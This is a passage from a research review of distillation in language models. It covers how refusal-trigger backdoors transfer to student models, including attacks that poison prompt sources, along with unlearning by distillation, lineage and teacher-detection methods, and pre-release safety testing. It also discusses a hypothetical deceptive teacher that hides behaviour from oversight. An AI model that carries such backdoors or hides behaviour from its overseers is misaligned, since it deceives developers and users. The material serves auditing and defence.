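Mansurov's students trained on 1,500 times fewer examples than that. Their result shows that a modest amount of text transfers little of a backdoor, but it doesn't show that larger amounts are safe. The need for so much text also fits the earlier finding that random token sampling hides most of the signal in a small dataset.

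The students that did pick up the refusal trigger wrote their own refusals and never repeated the fixed sentence their teacher had learned. Some gave the trigger as the reason for refusing. One student declined to write a database query because the made-up word was not valid in the query language, and another suggested that the number 19152 might be a mistake in the year. A developer could easily take these replies for sensible objections to a badly written request.

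### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data

Those explanations raise the possibility that the students had learned to object to any odd string. Mansurov's team compared requests with and without the trigger, but did not try other meaningless words in its place. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, made that comparison using a pair of meaningless letters as the trigger and six other pairs as controls. They measured a model's selectivity:

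$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

*A* is the share of requests the model refuses when they contain the trigger, and each *C* is the share it refuses when they contain one of the control pairs instead. A selectivity of 1 means the model always refuses with the trigger and never with the controls. A selectivity of 0 means it refuses equally often with both, as it would if it always refused or never refused.

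In one case, the teachers were Qwen models that had learned the trigger at random positions in the request. They refused 96% of requests with the trigger and 51% of those with a control pair, so their selectivity, the difference between the two rates, was 45 percentage points. Their students refused 16% with the trigger and 19% with a control pair, a selectivity of −3 points. The students refused more often than an ordinary model would, but they had not learned to recognise the trigger.

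The researchers trained every student on 3,000 prompts, of which 150 contained the trigger. This could happen in practice if an attacker tampered with one of the sources a developer collects prompts from. The teacher responded to all the prompts, refusing the 150 with the trigger, and the students learned from both its text and its probabilities.

To find out what the teacher contributed, the researchers trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher. People had written the answers to the ordinary prompts, and the researchers supplied the refusal for the 150 triggered prompts. The table compares the average selectivity of all three kinds of model.

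| Model family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student trained without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Llama, random | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Gemma, random | 0.858 | 0.537 | 0.098 |
| Qwen, end of request | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, end of request | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, end of request | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |

When the trigger was always at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned it almost as well from the 150 examples alone, without a teacher. An attacker who can write both prompts and answers could therefore plant this kind of backdoor in a student even if its developer had checked the teacher thoroughly.

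The Qwen students needed a teacher to learn the same trigger. Students trained on the teacher's answers without its probabilities reached a selectivity of 0.398, so most of the teacher's help came through its text. Their training data had the same refusals to triggered prompts as the data without a teacher, so the difference must have come from the 2,850 ordinary answers. The researchers suggest that another Qwen model's style is easier for the student to learn than human writing, which leaves the student more capacity for the few examples with the trigger, but they did not test this directly.

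Selectivity alone can be misleading. The Qwen teachers trained with the trigger at the end had almost zero selectivity because they refused about 99 percent of requests with any of the letter pairs. Their students learned a more precise backdoor than the teachers had, refusing 95 percent of requests with the trigger and only 44 percent with the controls.

Selectivity can also fall for different reasons. The Qwen students with random positions hardly learned the backdoor. The Gemma students with random positions inherited it in a broader form. They still refused 79 percent of requests with the trigger, but they also refused 26 percent with the controls, compared with 14 percent for their teachers.

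The position of the trigger in the training data also determined where it worked in the student. Three Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of requests still refused 44, 84 and 89 percent of them when it was in the middle. Their students refused 10 to 14 percent with the trigger in the middle, but 85 to 88 percent with it at the end. Someone who tested the students only with the trigger in the middle would have wrongly concluded that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

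When Sumit and colleagues removed all triggered prompts from the students' training data, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family. Mansurov and colleagues found transfer without any triggered examples, but the two results do not necessarily conflict, because Sumit's team counted only refusals that used the teacher's exact wording. By that measure, every student in Mansurov's experiment would also have scored zero, including the one that refused 85.5 percent of triggered requests in its own words.

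Auditors should therefore test the teacher and the student on the same requests, with the trigger, with similar strings and with neither. Sumit and colleagues also recommend trying the trigger in several positions and training a comparison student without the teacher, to see whether the data alone can produce the backdoor. Mansurov's results suggest also checking for refusals in different words. None of these comparisons would find a trigger that the auditor doesn't already know or suspect.

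### Benchmark knowledge in number sequences

Mansurov and colleagues also claim that knowledge of a test can pass through number sequences, although a trigger can't. They fine-tuned some teachers on questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and others on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They then tested the students on the same GPQA questions the teachers had trained on, but on different questions from ARC-Challenge.

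Any further training might change a student's score, so the team repeated the experiment for Qwen3-0.6B with a clean teacher, one that had not trained on either test. These are the results for students that trained on text:

| Test and training examples | Before distillation (%) | After clean teacher (%) | After test-trained teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, numbers | 26.26 | 28.28 | 29.80 |
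| GPQA, ordinary answers | 26.26 | 26.26 | 31.31 |
| ARC-Challenge, numbers | 50.00 | 47.44 | 56.31 |
| ARC-Challenge, ordinary answers | 50.00 | 49.23 | 57.25 |

On GPQA, the student gained 3.54 points from number sequences, but the clean teacher's numbers produced 2.02 of them. The remaining 1.52 points amount to three questions out of 198. On a test of that size, a score near 30 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, and guessing would give 25 percent. This is therefore very weak evidence that the numbers carried any knowledge of the test.

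The ARC result is harder to dismiss because the test has far more questions and the student scored 8.87 points higher when trained on numbers from the test-trained teacher than on numbers from the clean one. However, Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC from number sequences. The researchers point out that Gemma-4B already scored 89.42 percent and had little room to improve. That explanation works less well for Gemma-2B, which started at 77.82 percent and ended at 77.99.

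The Qwen student may also have scored higher because it got better at choosing between lettered options, without learning any more science. The teachers, unlike the clean teacher, had learned to answer with a single letter in exactly the format that the test used, and their numbers might somehow have passed on that skill. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and each result comes from one training run.

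The smaller Qwen student gained twice as much on ARC from the numbers as the one that shared its teacher's starting weights (6.31 points compared with 3.07). This is also odd, because subliminal learning is usually weaker between different models. The smaller student had more room to improve, but the gain could also have a cause other than subliminal learning.

### Removing an ability by distillation

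A developer may not want a student to inherit certain abilities, such as detailed knowledge of how to make biological weapons. Unlearning is meant to remove such abilities from a trained model, but it usually only suppresses them. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), researchers trained a model to lose everything outside a chosen set of skills. After they fine-tuned it on just 400 ordinary examples, the success rate of attacks on it rose to about 40 percent.

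Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a student with random starting weights can copy its teacher's behaviour without acquiring an ability that has been suppressed in the teacher. Most of their experiments used small models they had trained themselves, so they knew what each one had learned. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. They trained another, with 300 million weights, on arithmetic, then tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

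They also trained comparison models without the unwanted material. In their first experiment, they trained two students to match a comparison model's probabilities. One student started from the original model, which had been trained on the unwanted material, and the other started from random weights. Both matched the comparison model almost perfectly.

The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on the unwanted material for up to 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates (sizes of training step) and used the best result at each point. The student that started from the original model quickly regained the ability. The student that started from random weights took about as long as the comparison model, which had to learn it for the first time. Two models with almost the same outputs can therefore differ greatly in how quickly they learn an unwanted ability.

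A developer with a comparison model wouldn't need unlearning, so the main experiment did without one:

1. Train the original model to suppress the unwanted ability. The most successful method pushed the model towards giving every token the same probability on the unwanted material, while keeping its predictions on other text unchanged.
2. Use the suppressed model as the teacher. Train a student with random weights to match its probabilities on the original training text, including the unwanted material.
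3. Fine-tune the student on the unwanted material and measure how quickly the ability returns.

The students relearned the unwanted abilities much more slowly than models that had only been through the first step, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the comparison models. The method worked less well when the teacher was poor. One suppression technique left a teacher with 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on multiplication and division, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for the best technique. The weaker teacher's student resisted relearning better than the teacher itself but did worse than the other students.

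Training from random weights is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here θ stands for a model's weights, *N* for random noise and β for the strength of the noise. If α is 0.6, the student starts with 40 percent of each of the suppressed model's weights, plus some noise. The suppressed model then acts as the teacher until the student has recovered at least 95 percent of its performance on the wanted material, or has gone through the training text once. Larger values of α made the unwanted ability harder to relearn, but they also made the repair take longer.

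At its strongest setting, this method produced a model as resistant as one newly trained on perfectly filtered data, using a reported 60 to 80 percent of the computation. Developers needed to label only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

The computing figure compares only the number of training steps, so it leaves out the compute needed to run the teacher. A teacher of the same size adds about a third to the arithmetic in each step. If the steps are otherwise equal, the total is roughly 80 to 107 percent of the compute needed for retraining, so most of the saving is in labelling. A developer who plans to distil anyway needs much less extra compute, because only the suppression step is new.

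In an Alignment Forum discussion titled *distillation robustifies unlearning*, one reader argues that the method may be a form of data filtering. If the teacher gives useless predictions on harmful text and normal ones elsewhere, the student in effect learns only from text the teacher treats as harmless. Using a separate classifier to remove harmful text might then work just as well. On this view, the method would also share a classifier's weakness, because the student could learn from any harmful text the teacher failed to recognise.

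### Tests on larger models

Lee and colleagues also tried the damage-and-repair method on Google's Gemma-2-2B. They tested it with WMDP, a set of questions that measures hazardous knowledge in subjects such as biology and cyberattacks. The method made this knowledge harder to restore by retraining, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88 percent. Some other unlearning methods offered a similar balance between safety and usefulness. The researchers suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as Google used to pretrain the model.

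Training from random weights with too little data can fail completely. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, a randomly initialised model trained only on the skills to be kept never learned to write basic sentences and scored nearly zero. Most developers avoid this problem by starting from an existing base model, but they then lose the protection that Lee's team found. If a Qwen base model already has hazardous knowledge, a student built on it may keep that knowledge even if its teacher has none.

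Shang and colleagues tested a student of that kind. Their teacher was Deep Ignorance, a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data. The student, Zephyr-7B, already knew the hazardous material, and they used on-policy distillation to train it to imitate the teacher on biology text. For comparison, they applied an ordinary unlearning method to another copy of Zephyr.

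| Model | Hazardous biology score (%) | After fine-tuning on mathematics (%) | Usefulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance (teacher) | 24.63 | 25.19 | 42.19 |
| Zephyr, ordinary unlearning | 28.07 | 36.25 | 56.94 |
| Zephyr, distilled | 31.32 | 31.97 | 51.43 |

The distilled student had slightly more knowledge of hazardous biology at first, but regained much less after further training. The trade-off was a lower mathematics score, 17.89 percent compared with 32.45 percent for the other Zephyr model.

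Random starting weights may still be necessary despite this result, because Shang's team fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, while Lee's team deliberately retrained the ability it had removed. A customer's harmless fine-tuning might not restore the distilled Zephyr's knowledge of biology, but deliberate retraining still could. Lee's first experiment suggests that it would, because that student also started from weights that contained the unwanted ability.

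### Why subliminal learning and unlearning give different results

Distillation can transfer a preference for owls through lists of numbers but fail to transfer the ability to use an entire language. Three differences between the experiments probably explain this. The table's descriptions of ordinary outputs are partly inferred from the results because most of the researchers did not measure those outputs separately.

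| Property of the teacher | Student's starting weights | Training signal | Effect on ordinary outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for owls | Same as teacher's | Written numbers | Small but constant | Student prefers owls |
| Refusal trigger | Same, or a smaller model's | Text | Too small to notice | At most 3 percent refusals with the designed trigger |
| Refusal trigger | Same, or a smaller model's | Probabilities on ordinary answers | Probably small | 19 to 85.5 percent refusals with the designed trigger |
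| Suppressed Korean | Random | Probabilities, including on Korean text | Teacher's training removed it | Student relearns Korean slowly |

A student that starts with an ability may keep it even if it learns to imitate a teacher that lacks it. Starting from the same weights as the teacher also helps a student pick up traits it did not start with, as in the owl experiments. A student that starts from random weights has neither the old ability nor the structure it would need to pick up a trait from small changes in the teacher's numbers.

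How much of a faint pattern a student can learn depends on the training signal. This is why a student learned the French trigger from 90,000 examples when it trained on the teacher's probabilities, but needed millions when it trained only on text.

The property also has to affect what the teacher writes or predicts during distillation. A preference for owls is active all the time. Blank and colleagues produced the transfer without an owl prompt by steering the teacher's activations in the owl direction while it wrote numbers. A backdoor is mostly inactive when its trigger is absent, so ordinary text contains little sign of it. In Lee's experiments, the student saw Korean text, but the teacher's predictions for it were deliberately useless.

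Another reason may be how much the student has to learn, although none of these studies tested this. A pretrained student can already write about owls and refuse requests, so it only needs to learn when to do so. A student with random weights would have to learn Korean from scratch, which takes far more information than a slight change in probabilities could carry.

In a later blog post, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, Lee speculates that distilling a deceptive model into a student with random weights could make the student honest, since it would learn how the teacher pretends to behave and not what the teacher hides. Lee also warns that damaging or replacing the old weights does not guarantee that an ability is gone.

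The results with refusal triggers give reason to doubt that Lee's method would keep a deceptive teacher's hidden behaviour out of the student. Gemma-2B did not share its teacher's weights, yet it refused 56.5 percent of triggered requests after being trained to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary answers. Gemma-2B was already pretrained, so a student with random weights might have learned less. But Lee's method, like the Gemma-2B experiment, trains the student on the teacher's probabilities. If the hidden behaviour affected those probabilities even slightly, the student could learn some of it.

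## How a model's ancestors can be identified

The hidden traits a student picks up depend partly on its teacher and partly on whether the two started from the same weights. Someone checking a downloaded model would therefore want to know its base model and its teacher, but its Hugging Face page may name neither. The base model is much easier to identify, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to those of its base model. A teacher contributes no weights, so the only evidence of it is the student's behavior.

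### Comparing weights

Two models trained separately from random starting weights end up with unrelated weights in any given position, even if they have the same design. A close match between two models' weights is therefore strong evidence of a common origin. It doesn't show which model came first, because the distance between their weights is the same in both directions.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) determines which of two related models descends from the other by adding a third model from the same family, called a witness. The method treats each model as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Different fine-tuning runs tend to move a base model in unrelated directions, so the directions from the base model to two of its derivatives are roughly at right angles. The directions from one derivative to the base model and to the other derivative are more similar,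 because both involve undoing the first derivative's fine-tuning.

A model with only two weights shows the idea. Put the base model at (0, 0) and its derivatives at (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the base model, the angle between the derivatives is 90 degrees, which has a cosine of 0. From the derivative at (1, 0), the angle between the base model and the other derivative is 45 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.71. For real models, the researchers calculate the same cosine:

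$$C(a;b,w)=\frac{\langle \theta_b-\theta_a,\ \theta_w-\theta_a\rangle}{\|\theta_b-\theta_a\|\,\|\theta_w-\theta_a\|}$$

Here θ is a model's weights, *a* and *b* are the pair, and *w* is the witness. The cosine is calculated once from each model in the pair, and the model that gives the lower value is the likely parent. The cosine averaged 0.023 from the parent and 0.553 from the child.

The test set had 176 language models in 16 families. With one witness, the method got the direction of descent right 95.3 percent of the time, and averaging over every available witness raised this to 99.4 percent. Older rules based on each model's weights separately were right about 75 percent of the time. A variant that compares only the main directions of change identified the base model in all 16 families.

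Errors were more likely when the child had changed much less than the witness, or when the two had changed in similar directions. The rule works when the cosine between their changes is less than half the ratio of the size of the child's change to the size of the witness's. If the child has changed a tenth as much as the witness, the cosine has to be below 0.05.

The method assumes that the investigator already knows which models belong to the family, which is fairly easy to establish. On the same models, an existing test that compares only outputs found 146 of the 160 true links between base models and derivatives, and wrongly linked 1 of 2,400 unrelated pairs. Telling a parent and child from two siblings is harder, with an accuracy of 82.4 percent averaged over the two kinds of pair. The method can also identify a merged model as a descendant of its base model, but can't identify which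 models went into the merge.

The researchers took the correct answers from Hugging Face pages, so their accuracy figures depend on what uploaders chose to declare. If an uploader had left out an intermediate model, the test would have counted the grandparent as the correct answer.

### Evidence over several generations

Most of the derivatives in that test came directly from a base model. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, measured how the evidence fades over longer chains. They build an extra model to represent what fine-tuning changed:

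$$\theta_{\text{change}} = \theta_0 + \theta_{\text{parent}} - \theta_{\text{child}}$$

The first term is the set of weights that the parent itself started from. The researchers run the parent, the child and the extra model on the same inputs. A small network, which they have trained on known pairs, then scores how well the child and the extra model together account for the parent's behaviour. They built four-generation families of image classifiers and found these typical scores:

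| Relation to the model | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| Parent | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| Grandparent | 0.54 to 0.57 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.39 to 0.45 |
| Unrelated | 0.00 to 0.20 |

On language models from Hugging Face, the method recognised 97 percent of true relationships in a Llama family and wrongly flagged 2 percent of unrelated pairs. In a Qwen family, it recognised 99 percent and wrongly flagged 1 percent. Those families had only 27 and 51 derivatives, respectively. The method also needs the parent's starting weights, so it is better suited to disputes in which the parent model's owner supplies evidence than to investigations by outsiders.

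The researchers then tried to hide a classifier's origin by distilling it into a small network of a different design. The small network contained none of the original weights, so they distilled it back into the original design and tested that copy. They detected the link 76 percent of the time when the small network was 65.4 percent accurate, and 36 percent of the time when it was 48.6 percent accurate. They call the 76 percent rate "almost perfect detection", which overstates the result. The original classifier was 89.9 percent accurate, so these small networks were rather poor copies.

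### Family trees without the weights

Some models are available only through a paid service, so outsiders can't inspect their weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers family trees using only the probabilities that models give to chosen texts. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's examples, and later derivatives inherit most of the increase. A child should therefore show a gain over its parent on exactly one task.

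Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model for mathematics and then fine-tunes the result for translation. Compared with the mathematics model, the final model has a gain on translation only. Compared with the base model, it has gains on both. To score a possible parent *f* of model *m*, the method takes the largest gain and subtracts either the second-largest gain or the largest loss, whichever is bigger:

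$$s(f\to m)=\delta_{(1)}-\max\big(\delta_{(2)},\,|\delta_{\min}|\big)$$

Each δ is the average change in log probability on one task. In a made-up example with gains of 0.5 on translation and 0.4 on mathematics, the true parent scores 0.5 and the grandparent 0.1. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

The researchers built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. The method found the right parent 74 percent of the time when they used the actual training examples, and 55.8 percent of the time when they used new examples of the same tasks. Assuming that every model came straight from the base model would have been right 31.7 percent of the time. The method did worst on trees that started from a Llama model with 8 billion weights, where it found only 23.3 percent of the parents with new examples, fewer than that assumption would have. Comparing the models' weights recovered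 every link in every tree, but didn't show which of the two linked models was the parent.

The method also requires the investigator to know every task used for fine-tuning, and the collection to contain every intermediate model. It does not cover merged models. Developers often don't publish intermediate versions on public sites. If a model's real parent is missing, the algorithm would still assign it one, and the output would give no sign of the error.

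### Finding a teacher with an earlier checkpoint

Companies that suspect someone of distilling their models usually look for unusual activity in customer accounts. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for evidence in the student model instead. Their method requires an earlier checkpoint, a version of the student saved before the suspected distillation. The student's base model is the best choice when it is available, so the first step is often to identify it.

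1. Choose some candidate teachers and collect their answers to public questions.
2. Calculate the student's average loss on each answer. A lower loss means that the student gives the answer a higher probability.
3. Calculate the earlier checkpoint's loss on the same answers.
4. Subtract the student's loss from the checkpoint's, and average the result for each candidate.
5. Compare the two candidates with the highest averages, and test whether the gap between them could be chance.

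Here is an example with invented numbers. An investigator suspects that a model learned from teacher A, B or C.

| Candidate | Checkpoint's loss | Student's loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The student's loss is lower than the checkpoint's by 0.40 on A's answers, the largest fall and 0.25 more than the fall on B's. This means that the student typically gives each of A's tokens about 1.5 times the probability that the checkpoint did. The student predicts B's answers best, but so did the checkpoint, perhaps because B's plain style is easy for any model to predict.

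One candidate teacher will always score highest, even if the student learned from none of them. The investigator therefore compares that candidate's average lead with a threshold set using models whose teachers are known. If the lead has a standard deviation of 0.5 across 200 questions, its standard error is 0.5/√200, or about 0.035. With a threshold of 0.07, a lead of 0.25 would be about five standard errors above the threshold. A lead of 0.10 would be less than one standard error above it, and the investigator could not name a teacher.

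Rawat and colleagues make the significance test stricter when there are more candidate teachers, because the best of many will look good by luck. They also repeat the test on a second set of questions and name a teacher only if both sets give the same significant result.

### Tests on students with known teachers

The researchers trained 24 small students on about 1,000 answers each from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the 19 that had improved at mathematics. They then ranked these three models and one other as candidate teachers for each student, and the true teacher ranked first for all 19. When they ranked the candidates by the student's loss alone, without a checkpoint for comparison, the true teacher ranked first for only 2 of the 19, fewer than the roughly five expected from guessing.

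In one student, the evidence appeared after training on 32 answers. The method also worked with programming questions when the students had trained on mathematics. When the researchers had told the teacher to write in an unusual format, the method found the teacher of only two students out of four. This rose to three when they first showed the candidates a few of the student's own answers.

They also tested the six R1 students and s1.1-32B, which other developers had made. R1 ranked first among ten candidate teachers for all seven models. However, most of the six R1 students' reasoning examples came from an intermediate version of R1 that was not among the candidates. The test therefore found the right family of teacher but couldn't have distinguished between its versions.

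The result also depended on R1's written reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, the method did not identify the teacher of any of the seven. This is a serious weakness because some services, such as OpenAI's, provide only a summary of their models' reasoning.

It is harder to decide whether any of the candidates is the teacher. The method confirmed all 12 students of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B but only one of Llama's seven, because the leads for the other six were too small. The right threshold varies from teacher to teacher. A threshold based on the 19 small students gave the right decision in only 15 of 28 tests on the seven public models, little better than a coin toss. When the researchers set the threshold using other students of R1, 26 of the 28 decisions were right.

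An investigator may not have other students of the suspected teacher. To simulate this, the researchers set the threshold without using any of a teacher's students, then removed that teacher from the candidates. The method now wrongly identified another model as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students.

### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues then tried the method on three cases where nobody outside the companies knows the answer. In one, Alibaba had released a preview of its reasoning model QwQ-32B in November 2024 and the finished model in March 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in between. With the preview as the checkpoint, R1 was clearly the leading candidate on both sets of questions, which suggests that Alibaba may have used R1's answers to train the finished QwQ.

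If QwQ-32B learned from R1's answers, R1 is also an indirect teacher of Qwen3-32B, which learned from QwQ-32B's answers, and of the smaller Qwen3 models that learned from Qwen3-32B. But QwQ's writing might also have become more like R1's if Alibaba had simply used reinforcement learning to make it reason at greater length, because R1's answers were by far the longest among the remaining candidates. They averaged about 5,100 words on one set of questions, compared with about 2,800 for the next longest.

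For R1 itself, the leading candidates included OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview. The checkpoint was an older, much smaller DeepSeek model, which makes the comparison less reliable, so the researchers added a second test. The o1 and o3 models use unusual characters, such as special bullet points, more often than other models. The test measures how much a model's loss rises, relative to its checkpoint's, when the researchers replace those characters with plain-text codes.

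| Model | Checkpoint | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Four students trained on o1's answers | Their own base models | 0.057 to 0.073 |
| Nine comparison models | Earlier models in the same family | −0.073 to 0.037 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.937 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.321 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-2 XL | 0.831 |

R1's result is about 13 times as large as the result for any student known to have learned from o1, so it probably reflects something besides distillation. Changing the checkpoint changed GPT-OSS-120B's result from 0.321 to 0.831, so the test may partly measure how badly an old checkpoint handles unusual characters.

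Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary. One author works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the R1 test.

GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, has no suitable earlier checkpoint, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest among the possible ancestors. GPT-OSS could have learned from them, or all three could have a common ancestor in o1. The method can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers describe the conclusion as highly uncertain.

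### Finding a teacher from text alone

Many models go through more training after distillation, and outsiders may not have an earlier checkpoint. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim et al., 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that needs only the current outputs of the student and the candidate teachers. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech, which removes most of the subject matter and leaves the sentence structure. For example, "The doctor told her" becomes "determiner, noun, verb, pronoun". It then counts every sequence of three, four or five parts of speech.

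Each candidate's average counts form a profile, from which SCOUT drops the patterns that all candidates use about equally often. It then measures how far the student's answers are from each profile. A candidate with a very ordinary style will be close to everything, so SCOUT corrects for this:

$$Z(S,T)=\frac{1}{N\,\sigma_T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[d_i(S,T)-\mu_i(T)\big]$$

Here *d* is the distance between the student's answer to question *i* and candidate *T*'s profile, μ is the average distance of the other candidates' answers from the same profile, and σ measures how much those distances vary. The candidate with the lowest score is the likely teacher.

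The researchers tested 12 public models that other groups had made from the R1 students with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Ten had been through further reinforcement learning or similar training without any new answers from R1. The table shows how many of the 12 each method traced to R1, using two sets of mathematics questions and two sets of conversational prompts.

| Questions | SCOUT | Checkpoint from before distillation | Checkpoint from after distillation |
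|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| s1 (mathematics) | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| OASST1 (conversation) | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Dolly (conversation) | 12 | 4 | 2 |

The last two columns use Rawat and colleagues' method, which works on mathematics if the investigator has the right checkpoint. If the checkpoint is from after the distillation, both it and the student have learned from R1, so R1's effect mostly cancels out and the method measures the later training instead. An investigator could easily use such a checkpoint by mistake when a model's page lists an R1 student as its base.

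SCOUT also did well on small students like those in the earlier experiment. It confirmed the teacher of 18 of the 19 trained on mathematics and of 15 in a similar group trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT never named a wrong model. But the 12 public models all descend from R1, which has a distinctive style and was always among the candidates in that test. The results are weaker evidence that SCOUT can identify teachers whose writing is harder to tell apart.

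### Synthesised inputs and expert routing

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how to identify a student's teacher when the investigator has the student's weights but none of its training data. For image classifiers, the investigator trains a generator to make artificial images that the student classifies with confidence, then checks which candidate teacher classifies them most similarly. With 100 images, the better of two similarity scores identified the right teacher 89 percent of the time among four candidates on a simple image set, and 79 percent of the time among three on a harder one. For image generators, the investigator gives each model an empty prompt and compares the resulting pictures. This identified the right teacher for all ten students.

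The researchers haven't tested the method on language models. It also became unreliable when matching the teacher made up less than half of the student's training loss, because the student was then no closer to its teacher than to an unrelated model.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, use the routing in mixture-of-experts models to identify a model's ancestors. They record which experts the model uses for each subject and which ones it tends to use together. If a model has no experts, or its owner hides them, they train a stand-in model with experts to imitate its answers and examine the stand-in's routing.

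The test used nine pairs of students. In each pair, one student was trained on R1's answers and the other without a teacher. Using stand-ins for both R1 and the students, the method identified the distilled student in all nine pairs. A real investigation is harder because it usually involves a single model, with no matching model known not to have been distilled from the suspected teacher. The stand-ins also learned from only 280 prompts, so it isn't clear how much of the result comes from routing and how much from similarities in the text they copied.

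### Chains with several teachers and stages

The clearest results for language models come from students that learned from one teacher's written answers, but real models often have a more complicated history. For example, one student in the earlier experiments on good and bad teachers started as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and then learned from a larger R1 student that had been through more reinforcement learning. Comparing weights should trace this model back to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the checkpoint, Rawat and colleagues' method would probably identify R1 as the teacher. The more recent teacher would be hard to distinguish from R1 because it had also learned from R1.

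That student also learned by on-policy distillation, so it never trained on its second teacher's text. Neither Rawat's team nor Jang's tested such students. A teacher that only scores tokens might leave weaker or different traces in its student's sentence structure.

Even when a model has a simple history, its true teacher can be hard to tell apart from similar candidates. Jang and colleagues report that SCOUT named exactly the right teacher much less often when they added that teacher's close relatives to the candidates. An investigator may only be able to name a group of related models.

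A method that names only one teacher will miss the others when a model has several. X-Coder, a programming model that Rawat and colleagues also examined, learned from R1 and a large Qwen3 model, among others. The ten candidates included R1 but not the Qwen3 model, so the test could not have found both. Jang's team studied Dream-7B, whose training data included answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its style moved closer to that of both teachers, and four later derivatives stayed closer too. But the researchers knew which two models to look for, and they measured how the style moved towards each one instead of using SCOUT to identify them.

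Developers may also use one model to write the answers and another to rewrite them. Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two their method would identify.

### Using lineage in safety tests

Knowing the base model helps a safety tester decide where to start. Ogawa and colleagues cite research showing that jailbreaks developed on a pretrained model work better on its derivatives than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models. They also cite a method of detecting backdoors that compares a derivative's weights with its base model's, and works less well without the base model's weights.

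A tester who knows which model was the teacher has a better idea of which behaviours to test for. If the teacher tends to delete files, the tester can check whether the student does too. If the teacher and student also share a base model, the tester has more reason to look for habits that never appeared in the training text.

Identifying a student model's ancestors does not show that it inherited a particular flaw from them. The six R1 students learned from the same examples, yet in the Chinese safety tests some gave fewer harmful responses than the models they were compared with, and others gave more. A model can also have a flaw that none of its ancestors had. In the experiments with letter pairs, some students learned a backdoor from 150 examples in their training data, without a teacher.

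A search that finds no teacher is even weaker evidence, because the real teacher may not have been among the candidates or its reasoning may have been hidden. Jang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning can also make an earlier teacher impossible to identify with any method they tried. An unsafe habit might survive that fine-tuning after the evidence of its source is gone, but none of these studies measured which lasts longer.

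## What developers, hosting platforms and lawmakers can control

Nobody can reliably identify a model's teacher after training, so anyone who wants to limit what students inherit has to act before then. The original developer has the most control before it publishes a model's weights and very little once people have copies. A company that keeps its weights private can still restrict who collects its model's answers. Hosting platforms can take down derivatives and lawmakers can give developers legal duties, but neither can delete copies that people have already downloaded.

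### Testing and filtering before release

People who download a model can remove its refusals, so a developer that tests only the finished model learns little about how others could use it. It can learn more by removing the refusals itself and testing again. Anthropic did this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI (Zhipu). GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts, and without its safety restrictions it complied with every harmful request in the tests, according to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). A developer that gets such results before release can still withhold the model. An outside company such as Anthropic usually has to wait until the weights are public, and by then it can only warn people.

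A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to give if someone removes its refusals. Deep Ignorance did this with hazardous biology. But a developer has to decide what to filter before pretraining starts, and correcting a mistake means repeating the pretraining.

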